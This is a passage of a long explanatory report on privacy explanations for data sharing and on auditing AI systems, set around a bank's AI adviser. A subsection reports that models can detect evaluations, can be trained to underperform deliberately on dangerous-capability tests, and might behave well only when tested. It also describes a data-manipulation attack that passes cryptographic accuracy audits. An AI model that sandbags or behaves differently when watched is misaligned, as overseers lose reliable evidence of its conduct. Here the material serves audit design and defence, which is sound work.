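Naming the threat roughly tripled the odds of a correct answer about malicious software in three of the four scenarios. Plain wording helped people work out who could access the data, though the improvement was statistically significant in only one scenario. No wording significantly changed people's willingness, and between 20% and 22% were definitely willing, depending on the scenario.

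All these participants read that a trusted execution environment would protect their data, so the survey compared different wordings and had no group without protection. The second survey, of 497 people, added a group that read about the environment without an explanation of it, and gave some of the others a page of frequently asked questions. Neither the explanations nor the questions page significantly changed participants' willingness.

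The information did change what people thought of the technology. Among people who received some information, 80% said the environment made them feel their data was at least somewhat safe, compared with 52% of those who received none. But the information made no significant difference to how they felt about the people handling the data, the organisation or its purpose.

When participants explained in their own words why their data might be unsafe, they most often mentioned past data breaches (42 responses), possible future uses of the data (28), unnecessary collection (24) and the use of AI (19). Others feared bugs in the protected software or the sale of their data. A sealed processor doesn't prevent unnecessary collection or the sale of data. Some people disliked being told that something was "trusted".

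Participants understood the environment's protections better than its limits, correctly answering 86.5% of questions about the protections but only 71.5% of those about the limits. In the first survey, 87% knew that the research or development team could access the data, but only 57% realised that the same team could steal it. The questions page made some answers about limits worse, so extra information can leave people overconfident.

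### Promises about donated health data

In *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, a study presented in February 2026, Wang, De Viti and colleagues tested privacy promises instead of technical explanations. They asked 494 US adults to imagine that an organisation developing a treatment for a disease wanted their medical record. The organisation was a company for some participants and a non-profit for others. Most participants read one of four guarantees, and some of them also read that outside experts, or anyone who wished, could check the technology. A comparison group read no guarantee.

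The table gives the results for companies when the guarantee appeared without any mention of checks. With no guarantee, 58% would have donated.

| Company's guarantee | Expected this protection without the guarantee | Expected it with the guarantee | Would donate with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes identifying details | 26% | 68% | 58% |
| Lets only authorised scientists see the data | 37% | 58% | 68% |
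| Deletes the data after a set time | 37% | 67% | 67% |
| Uses the data only for this treatment | 37% | 74% | 53% |

The last guarantee doubled the share of people who expected the company to stick to its stated purpose, but slightly fewer people were willing to donate. That drop is not evidence of an effect on its own, because each group had only 18 or 19 people, so one person changes a result by about five percentage points.

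Estimates are steadier when all the groups that read a guarantee are combined. When a company asked, 64% of people would donate with a guarantee and 58% without. When a non-profit asked, 73% would donate with a guarantee and 71% without. (The paper's introduction gives 89% for non-profits without a guarantee, but its detailed results give 71%.) Only 19 people were asked by a company without a guarantee, so the 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference runs from about −17 to +29 points. Wang and colleagues found no direct effect of guarantees on willingness, but they could easily have missed one large enough to matter.

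The researchers suggest that guarantees work indirectly, by raising people's expectations of privacy, which then make them more willing to donate. The experiment supports the first step for companies, but the evidence for the second is a correlation. People who expected a company to stick to its stated purpose had about three times the odds of being willing to donate, but those who already think well of drug companies may both expect good conduct and want to help.

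Non-profits had less to gain from a guarantee because, even without reading one, 76% of people expected a non-profit to use the data only for the stated purpose. Wang and colleagues warn that this confidence may be undeserved.

The study measured people's stated willingness to donate medical records, and nobody actually donated one. The researchers treat stated willingness as an upper limit on how many people would donate, since people tend to overstate what they will do. That limit applies to the number of donors, not to the effect of a privacy guarantee. If people overstate equally with and without a guarantee, the difference between the groups could still be about right.

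### A study in which sharing rose

The best evidence that a privacy guarantee can increase people's stated willingness to share data comes from a German study. In *Replication*, Kühtreiber, Pak and Reinhardt (2022) repeated parts of a 2020 study by Xiong and colleagues, whose participants probably came mostly from the United States and India. The German participants imagined a health app that asked 14 questions, half of them on sensitive subjects such as medication and income. For each question, they chose whether to withhold the answer, let the app use it only on their phone, or let the app also send it to the company's server.

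One group read about central differential privacy and another about the local version, which adds noise on the user's phone. The comparison group read about neither. The table shows how often people would have shared their answer with the server.

| Study and type of question | No guarantee | Central version | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, less sensitive | 48% | 57% | 58% |
| Germany, sensitive | 26% | 40% | 39% |
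| Xiong and colleagues, less sensitive | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Xiong and colleagues, sensitive | 34% | 45% | 40% |

In both studies, sharing of sensitive answers was higher with a privacy guarantee. For less sensitive answers, sharing with a guarantee was higher in Germany but lower in the original study. A privacy notice may reduce sharing by reminding people of risks they had not been thinking about.

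The German increase may be partly an artefact of how participants were excluded. The researchers asked people in the two privacy groups to pick the correct description of differential privacy and removed those who got it wrong, 124 of 330 in one group and 135 of 330 in the other. The comparison group took no such test. The people left in the privacy groups had therefore read more carefully, and careful readers may differ in how much they share.

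The descriptions also named well-known users of the technique, including Harvard, Apple and Google, so those names may have reassured people more than the noise did. In a second experiment, one participant agreed to share because Google and Apple used the technique, but another refused because Google was involved.

The two privacy groups were about equally willing to share data with the server, although only the local version keeps true answers from the company. People seem to have responded to the general reassurance without noticing who could still see their data.

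### Explaining the process or the consequences

An explanation of a privacy technique can describe its process, such as adding random noise to answers, or its consequences, meaning who will and won't be able to see people's data. Most technical descriptions concentrate on the process, so readers have to work out the consequences themselves.

People often misunderstand what differential privacy protects. In their second experiment, Kühtreiber and colleagues gave 937 people one of 11 descriptions of it. Only 13% rated their description as hard to understand. But when asked whether an attacker who broke into the company's database could see their data, only 30% of those who read about the central version and 49% of those who read about the local version answered correctly. One description of the central version explicitly said that a break-in would expose personal information, yet only 49% of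 its readers answered correctly.

Willingness to share was highest (60%) among people who read that the local version would protect their privacy even if someone broke into the database, and lowest (47%) among people who read how data flows through the central version. The local version gives better protection and its description also stated a consequence, so the gap reflects both differences.

Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, designed a label that lists consequences as a food label lists ingredients. Its five rows state whether hackers, police with a court order, the organisation's staff, partner organisations and people who read published charts could see a person's information. In March 2023, 698 US respondents imagined that a non-profit wanted their medical records. Each read one of eight explanations of either the central or the local version of differential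 privacy. The researchers used the clearest text from Xiong and colleagues as a benchmark.

Explanations that included the label raised the average score by about one correct answer out of five. Text-only explanations did no better than the benchmark. The label had an advantage because its rows matched the test questions and people could reread it while answering. Smart and colleagues accept this but argue that the questions cover what people need to know before they share data, so a label that helps them look up the answers serves its purpose.

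People were poor judges of their own understanding. A text that described the process and compared it to a disguise made people feel they understood more but did not improve their answers. A company that chooses an explanation by asking people whether it was clear may therefore pick one that doesn't improve their understanding.

Explaining how the technique works is still useful, because a true statement with too little detail can sound like an empty promise. The label combined with a short account of how the technique works was the only explanation that significantly raised trust in the non-profit. In earlier interviews with 24 people, most had wanted to know how the protection worked. One survey respondent asked how else they could tell whether the protection was credible.

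Diagrams did not solve the problem. Smart and colleagues dropped theirs after five of the eight people who saw them called them confusing. The diagram of the central version showed hackers on the same side of a "privacy barrier" as the stored data, but two of the four people who saw it thought the barrier would keep hackers out.

None of the explanations significantly changed willingness to share compared with the benchmark. But the odds of sharing were about 1.5 times as high among people who read about the local version as among those who read about the central one. In the German app experiment, the two versions did equally well. A plausible reason for the difference is that the German descriptions focused on noise, while nearly all of those in *Models Matter* stated who could see the data. The two studies also took place in different countries and asked for different data.

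### How much risk people accept

In *To Share or Not to Share*, Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023) tried to find the highest epsilon, meaning the weakest differential privacy, that people would accept. In November 2022, they asked 311 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, to imagine that a non-profit wanted either their medical records for research or a month of their private messages to build a free language-learning app.

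Participants read that misuse could occur in one out of a certain number of cases, then pressed a key to share or refuse. The researchers had calculated each risk from an epsilon and the number of people in the data set, using a worst-case formula, but participants never saw or chose an epsilon. Each participant made 225 choices, covering 45 combinations of epsilon and data set size five times each in random order. The researchers then worked backwards to the epsilon at which people were equally likely to share or refuse.

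That threshold was 1.12 overall, 2.09 for medical records and 0.17 for messages. Weiss and colleagues take this as evidence that people consider their messages more sensitive than their medical records. However, the purposes also differed, and people may accept more risk for medical research than for a language app.

The threshold also rose with the number of people in the data set, from 0.31 with 10,000 people to 4.54 with 10 million. One person is harder to pick out of a larger group, so the formula gives a lower risk for the same epsilon. Weiss and colleagues expect that a language model trained on 10,000 people's records at an epsilon of 0.31 would probably be useless. A hospital with that many patients might therefore be unable to train a working model under a guarantee that most of them would accept.

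Engineers cannot copy these thresholds as a standard, because another formula would turn the same answers into different epsilons. The word "misuse" also covers more than differential privacy limits, since a dishonest employee can misuse records whatever epsilon the published model has. Every participant saw a stated risk, so the experiment cannot show whether giving people a number reassures them more than giving them none.

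### What chatbot users want

Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Most (82%) considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

Participants were less willing to give a chatbot wider access. On average, they refused to share their search history, email or device data in return for either more personal answers or a premium subscription priced at $200 a month, though some individuals may have agreed. The subscription is a weaker offer than $200 in cash, because many people would never pay that much for a chatbot.

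The refusal matters for companies that sell AI agents, since an agent can't manage someone's email without reading it. But Tran and colleagues described no safeguards when they made these offers, so the answers do not show that people would still have refused if given a privacy guarantee.

Another part of the survey did vary safeguards. Each participant judged 30 scenarios in which an organisation had received their ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing identifying details all made the sharing seem more appropriate. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

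### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. In the German app experiment, the comparison group read nothing about protection. In the studies of trusted execution environments and of the consequences label, nearly everyone read that some protection existed, and only the wording varied. A guarantee could therefore help even if the wording makes no difference. Wang and colleagues compared guarantees with no mention of protection, but their comparison groups were too small to rule out the rise of about 11 points that the German study found. Kühtreiber and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Cummings and colleagues in which descriptions of differential privacy raised expectations of privacy but not willingness to share.

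Privacy guarantees also fail when they address a fear that people don't have. Many respondents in the study by Smart and colleagues gave reasons for their decision that had little to do with the privacy technique. Some said they had nothing to hide, and others wanted to help research. In the study by Wang and colleagues, some people refused because a company would profit from data they gave away, an objection that better encryption doesn't address.

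A third reason is doubt about whoever makes the promise. People had much lower odds of agreeing to donate data to a company than to a non-profit, and 11% of those asked by a company said they refused because they disliked such organisations. Others doubted that anyone could keep such a promise. One participant said, "They can guarantee privacy all they want; things still get hacked."

The recipient mattered to Wang and colleagues' participants but not to Tran and colleagues', possibly because the studies asked different questions. Wang and colleagues asked about choosing to donate a medical record, which is partly a gift, and people care who benefits from a gift. Tran and colleagues asked about conversations that an organisation had already received. In that case, people may care most about whether anyone asked them first.

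In several studies, experience predicted willingness better than any explanation did. People who had used smart home devices had two to three times the odds of being more willing to buy the one McCall and colleagues asked about. Previous data donors had similarly higher odds of donating again. Experience may not cause this willingness, because people who worry less about privacy are more likely to have bought such a device or donated data in the first place.

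### Why the most persuasive explanation may not be the best

Smart and colleagues argue that companies should not use these studies to choose whichever text gets the most people to share. Under central differential privacy, for example, the police can obtain the true records with a court order. A patient who fears the police should refuse to share once she understands this. A vaguer text might get her to share, but only by hiding that risk from her.

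The results hint at the same conflict. The label alone improved understanding, but its readers' odds of sharing data were about half those of people who read the benchmark text. The 95% interval for that odds ratio runs from 0.26 to 1.04, so it narrowly includes 1, which would mean no difference. If the drop is real, some people may have refused because they understood the risks better.

One objection is that refusing to share data can also do harm. If patients withhold records because of a danger that the technique removes, they hinder medical research without gaining any privacy. Willingness is therefore still worth measuring, but separately for people with different fears. Local differential privacy should reassure someone who fears a break-in at the company's database, but an honest explanation of the central version should not. If both versions reassure people equally, whatever they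 fear, the explanation has probably misled some of them.

### Writing and testing a privacy explanation

For the bank's AI adviser, the evidence suggests the following rules.

- Find out what customers fear before writing anything. If most of them expect the bank to use their questions to sell loans, the bank should restrict that use and say so, because an account of its processors won't help.
- Put the consequences first. "Other programs on our servers cannot read your questions" is more useful to a customer than "we use confidential computing".
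- State the limits just as plainly, and do not leave customers to infer them. The bank might add: "Our staff can see the date and time of each question, and a court could order us to hand over that record."
- Add a sentence or two about how the protection works, with a link for those who want more. Leave out words such as "trusted", which ask for the customer's conclusion in advance.
- Test understanding with factual questions, including several about what the technique does not do. Customers' own ratings of clarity are a poor substitute.
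- Compare at least three randomly chosen groups: one that reads nothing about protection, one that reads only that it exists, and one that reads the full explanation. If the bank removes people who fail an attention check, it should give every group the same check.
- Recruit enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sharing from 50% to 55%, the bank needs about 1,600 people in each group. For a rise to 60%, it needs about 400.
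- Finish with a real choice. The bank could show different explanations to randomly chosen customers and record how many connect an outside account to the adviser, and how many disconnect it a month later. It should do this only with protections that are already working, since real customers would be relying on them.

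## Auditing how well an AI system performs

A bank's AI adviser can resist every attack and keep customers' data private but still give them wrong answers. A performance audit systematically checks, against stated criteria, how well a system does its task, for whom and under what conditions. For an adviser that answers questions about fees and account rules, an audit would go roughly as follows.

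1. The auditor and the bank fix the claim to check. "Our adviser is accurate" is too vague to test. "The version released on 1 November correctly answers at least 93% of customers' questions about fees and account rules" is precise enough to turn out false.
2. The auditor chooses the measures before seeing any results. Otherwise someone can pick whichever measure flatters the adviser.
3. She draws a sample that resembles real use, ideally at random from questions that customers have asked. Staff who invent questions tend to write clearer ones than customers do.
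4. She scores the answers against the bank's official terms. Ideally, two people mark each answer separately and a third settles disagreements. If an AI judge does the marking, people check a sample of its work.
5. She reports each result with a confidence interval, along with the number of questions that the adviser refused to answer.
6. She sets a date for repeating the audit and lists the events that would bring it forward, such as a new model or a new schedule of fees.

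Many public claims about AI are too vague to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from published model descriptions and test reports, and found that 38% of all the claims and 26% of the safety claims were well supported. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unsupported claim is true.

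### What to measure

| Measure | What the auditor calculates | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of answers that are right | How often the adviser is wrong overall |
| Error by group | The share of wrong answers for each group of customers | An adviser that works well in English but not in Polish |
| Calibration | Whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time | Confident mistakes |
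| Consistency | Whether the adviser is right every time someone repeats or rewords a question | Right answers that depended on luck |
| Change over time | The same measures on fresh questions some months later | A decline after an update |

Calibration matters because people use a system's stated confidence to decide what to check. Suppose the adviser gives 400 answers with 90% confidence, but only 300 of them (75%) are right. A customer who checks only the answers given with low confidence will miss 100 errors. Good calibration isn't enough, though. An adviser that was right 60% of the time and always reported 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but customers couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

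### What 50 cases can show about a group

Suppose the adviser answers 950 of 1,000 sampled questions correctly. For a share p of n cases, an auditor can calculate a 95% confidence interval with Wilson's formula:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

Wilson's formula gives 93.5% to 96.2%, so the audit supports the bank's claim of at least 93% but would not support a claim of at least 95%. A simpler formula leaves out the terms with z², but it fails for extreme results. If the adviser got 50 out of 50 right, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives about 93% to 100%.

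Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions were in Polish and the adviser got 44 of them right. Its accuracy on Polish questions would be 88%, with an interval of about 76% to 94%. The overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the adviser serves these customers, because it would still have been about 91% even if every Polish answer had been wrong.

The auditor may report 88% as her best estimate for Polish questions and add that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Because the interval includes 93%, she cannot report that the adviser meets or misses the 93% standard in Polish.

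She also has some evidence that the adviser does worse in Polish than in other languages. It got 906 of the other 950 questions right, or 95.4%, and the 95% interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points. If language made no difference, six or more of the 50 errors would fall on Polish questions only about 3% of the time. But this reasoning holds only if she had decided in advance to look at Polish. If she checked ten groups of this size and reported the worst, there would be a nearly 30% probability that at least one looked this bad by chance.

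Even if the gap is real, the language may not be causing the errors. Polish-speaking customers may ask more often about international transfers, which have complicated fees. To separate the two explanations, the auditor could translate the same questions into both languages and compare the answers.

The number of additional questions she needs depends on the standard. If the true accuracy in Polish is 88%, she needs about 240 new questions for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 93%. If the standard were 90%, she would need about 1,900 because the gap is smaller. The questions should be new because the first 50 made her suspicious, and counting them again would bias the result towards confirming that suspicion.

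Only 5% of customers' questions are in Polish, so a random sample would have to include about 4,800 questions to yield 240 in Polish. Sampling the Polish questions separately takes less work. She then has to give them a weight of 5% when she calculates the overall accuracy, or the extra Polish questions will distort it.

### Why high accuracy can hide unreliability

A system that is right 97% of the time may fail on different questions each day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test by Google researchers, measures how many questions AI models answer correctly every time. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

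The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers calculated the probability that four randomly chosen attempts at each question in a family, 16 in total, would all be right.

A few wrong answers can lower this measure sharply. Suppose a model answers one question in a family of four correctly on five of six attempts, and the other three correctly on all six. Its ordinary accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But four attempts chosen at random from the six at the first question will all be correct only a third of the time, so its consistency score for the family is 33%.

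The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. The table compares some of the 18 models.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

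GPT-6.2 Astra was 6.6 points more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 on single attempts and 29.4 points ahead on consistency. The leading models solved at least one question in almost every family, so lack of ability does not explain most of the failures.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its consistency score would have been about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. The actual score was much higher because the model tended to fail the same questions every time. This helps an auditor, who can find a repeatable error by asking once but is more likely to miss an error that appears one time in six. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always got wrong and half to answers that varied between attempts.

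These scores do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. They also do not show that people are more consistent. People got 91% of the original questions right, but each person answered a question only once and nobody tested them on the variants. Refusals also counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. A bank should report refusals separately, since a customer can phone the bank after a refusal but may act on a wrong answer.

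Single-attempt accuracy is a better guide than consistency to the risk a customer faces when she asks one question. Consistency matters more when an AI agent must complete a long series of steps and one mistake ruins the result. It also matters for fairness, because two customers who ask about the same fee should get the same answer.

### Who carries out the audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022), a study of people who audit algorithms, classifies auditors by their relationship to the company. The table adds the incentives each relationship is likely to create.

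| Auditor | Access | Independence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (the company's own staff) | Usually the most | Least | To catch faults before customers do, but also to avoid delaying a release |
| Commissioned (a firm that the company pays) | Whatever the contract allows | Partial | To protect its reputation, but also to keep the client |
| Independent (journalists, academics and others with no contract) | Often only what any user can see | Most | To find faults, and sometimes to publish striking ones |

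Internal auditors can get problems fixed, but companies rarely publish their findings. The press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring tool after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Independent auditors have done more to make the public aware of harm. ProPublica journalists, for example, found that a system for predicting reoffending was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants than white ones.

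Companies sometimes present audits they commission as more independent than they are. Pymetrics, which screens job candidates, paid for an audit that some of its own employees co-wrote, then marketed it as a "third-party audit". Its rival HireVue required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading its audit report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Pymetrics at least published its full method and results, so readers could judge the audit for themselves.

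Without inside access to an AI system, an auditor may be able to find a fault but not explain it. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose AI system charges people in some parts of town too much. An auditor could discover the pattern by submitting test applications. To find the cause, she would need the insurer's data, which date from a time when those areas had more young drivers and more accidents. Farley and Lansang want the law to require audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight.

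### What a certificate covers

Certification is a statement by a named body that a system, process or organisation has met a published standard.

A certificate for a system might cover how accurately one version of the bank's adviser answers one kind of question. A certificate for a process might cover how the bank tests each new version, without guaranteeing that any given version did well. A certificate for an organisation covers its policies, responsibilities and records. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is of this last type. A bank could meet it and still have an adviser that quotes the wrong fees, as long as the bank had procedures for finding and correcting such errors.

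*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that approval should apply to a specific use rather than to a model in general, and compares this to how societies license surgeons. A surgeon needs evidence of competence in a defined role, her results are open to review, and the authorities can withdraw her licence, but nobody has to explain how her brain works. By the same reasoning, a model that is good enough to draft a bank's letters would need separate approval before it could give investment advice.

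A licence of this kind requires someone to keep monitoring the system after approval, and this monitoring often seems to be missing in medicine. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 9.0% included a forward-looking study of the device in use.

### Audits of the most capable models

The bank's adviser probably runs on a model that another company built, so the bank also depends on checks by that company and its auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed those checks as of December 2025. Participation was voluntary. Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and most assessments examined a model once without following later updates. Developers sometimes did not name the evaluators they had used.

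The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. An early example is a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet, but at level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced.

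Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover what companies do with models internally. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 support this recommendation, because they happened during the companies' own testing. Auditors who examined only the public versions of the models would have missed them.

Experts disagree about who should audit AI systems. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and because a government that both regulates and audits AI would hold a lot of power over it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines auditing in nine industries and recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical audits, especially those that need access to a model's internals. It recommends leaving governance and security audits, and tests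 that need only a model's outputs, largely to private firms. It estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States could need hundreds of public employees for the work.

Both proposals include public oversight, so they disagree mainly about who should see the most sensitive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business from a private market. This is a reason to examine its argument closely, though governments do struggle to hire specialists.

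### The European Commission's powers

In the EU, some access to AI models no longer depends on the developer's goodwill. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the office may evaluate a model to check a company's compliance when the information it has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after a formal warning from the Commission's panel of scientific experts.

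The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details:

- The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it. This can extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have.
- It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for a developer to learn the test questions and train its next model on them.
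- It can appoint outside experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically rule them out.
- In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious harm.

These powers go well beyond what most private auditors get, but they yield information only if the Commission uses them. By early December, it had only asked for information about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of the system, because the office cannot judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how the company trained it. A company that gives misleading answers can face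 a fine.

The evaluation power covers general-purpose models, not every product built on them. Even a thorough evaluation of the underlying model would not show whether the bank's adviser quotes the right fees.

### How an audit can mislead

An audit overstates accuracy if the system was trained on the test questions. Suppose the system has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and gets 80% of the others right. It will score 84%, although its accuracy on new questions is 80%. Auditors usually guard against this by keeping questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and held back the rest.

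An audit can also cover too few tasks. Konrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks. On one complex task beyond the AI's ability, however, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. An auditor who tested only the other tasks would have recommended the AI for every task, including the complex one.

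A performance claim also has to specify the model's reasoning setting, because many models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score was 92.4% at a high setting and 74.3% at a low one. A company could pass an audit at the high setting and then save money by serving customers at the low one.

Audit results also go out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% for consistency and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%, so an auditor who applied the older result to the newer model would have greatly underestimated its consistency. If an update makes a model worse, the old result will overstate its performance. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and that the finding lapse automatically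 when those conditions change.

Money can bias an auditor's judgement, even without outright fraud. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors face the same danger because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and an auditor who loses one as a client may struggle to replace it. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

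#### Models that recognise a test

An audit is informative only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and some models can tell the two apart. Konrad and colleagues cite a study that gave models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Other research they cite shows that developers can train or instruct a model to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on other tests.

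The problem has persisted since Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, the company's public report on its testing of the two models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. This weakens the evidence from every test in which good behaviour might depend on that detection, though it does not prove that the model behaves worse when it detects no test.

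The risk that a model will behave better in a test than in normal use is greater for some claims than for others. There is no obvious reason a model would quote fees correctly only in a test. But a model that would misuse its access to customers' accounts might well not do so if it detected that it was being tested. To reduce the risk, an auditor can build tests from real customers' questions, leave out clues such as made-up company names, and compare the results with a sample of answers from normal use after release.

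### Proving that an audit ran as stated

An auditor who cannot inspect a model has to trust that the company ran the model it named. A dishonest company could use an expensive model for the audit and a cheaper one for its customers. Cryptography can rule out this substitution without revealing the model.

1. The company publishes a commitment to its model. This is a fingerprint like the one in an attestation report, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
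2. The auditor sends her test questions.
3. The company runs the model and returns the answers with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the answers came from the model with that fingerprint, and reveals nothing else about the model.
4. The auditor checks the proof, scores the answers and publishes the result next to the fingerprint.
5. The company can later attach similar proofs to the answers it gives customers, so that they can check that the same model produced them.

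The auditor doesn't have to repeat the model's calculations to check them. A neural network consists largely of multiplications of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose the company claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The auditor can choose a random column of zeros and ones, r, and check whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, one random check that A × B = C takes about 3 million multiplications, while calculating A × B by the standard method takes a billion. A wrong C passes each check at most half of the time, so the probability that it passes 20 independent checks is less than one in a million. In this simple version the auditor sees the numbers in the grids, and practical systems need further cryptography to hide them.

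Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that in current systems for language models, some steps take 100 to 200 times as much computation to verify as simple multiplications. Proving how a company trained a model is harder still. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that rules based on the amount of computing used in training currently rely on companies' own reports. Other experts consider zero-knowledge proofs promising for this purpose but impractical for the largest models, a judgement that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues dispute.

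Another method, which takes less computation, is to run the model and the test inside a trusted execution environment, which signs the score together with the fingerprints of the model and the test program. The auditor then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of relying on mathematics alone.

*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), a doctoral thesis, argues that responsible AI depends on technical methods that combine privacy with verification. With such methods, a company could prove a claim about its model without revealing trade secrets or personal data, which would remove one of the main reasons companies refuse audits.

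### The objection to verifiable audits

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that these methods can undermine the accountability they are supposed to provide. To make a governance question provable, researchers have to turn it into a calculation, which requires assumptions they seldom examine. If an assumption is false, a dishonest company can satisfy the proof while defeating its purpose. People may then trust the company more than they would have without the proof.

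*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on schemes that prove a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test cases. By manipulating the training data, the researchers produced a model with a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy on the audit's cases but with below 30% accuracy on new cases of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but it proved the model's accuracy only on the audit's cases.

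Better designs can close such loopholes. Luck and colleagues define a stricter requirement, that a certificate must reflect how the model performs on new cases, and prove that a redesigned procedure meets it. In an ordinary audit, the auditor can get much of the same protection by choosing her questions at random after the company has committed to its model.

No redesign can ensure that the auditor checks the right claim. The bank could prove beyond doubt that its adviser answered 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the proof would not show that nobody had looked at the Polish ones. It also would not show whether the questions resembled those of real customers or whether the official answers were right.

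But an audit without a proof has all these weaknesses too, and outsiders also have to trust the company about which model it ran. Adding a proof is an improvement as long as it doesn't replace the other checks. Paris and colleagues' objection is strongest when a proof does replace them, for example if a regulator accepts a certificate instead of inspecting the company, or if a company uses one to argue that nobody else needs access. They would keep verification, and call for researchers to combine technical methods with non-technical ones.

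The bank should publish the proof with the claim it covers, the name of whoever chose the questions, and the groups and uses that the audit left out. Someone outside the bank should have the right to add questions.

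## Whether seals, labels and audit results raise trust before use

A seal or label is a short public sign of a certificate or rating, meant for people who will not read the full audit. A thorough audit of a bank's AI adviser might fill 80 pages with sampling plans and confidence intervals, and few customers will open it. They are more likely to see a seal in the corner of the app, or a sentence saying that outside experts have checked the adviser.

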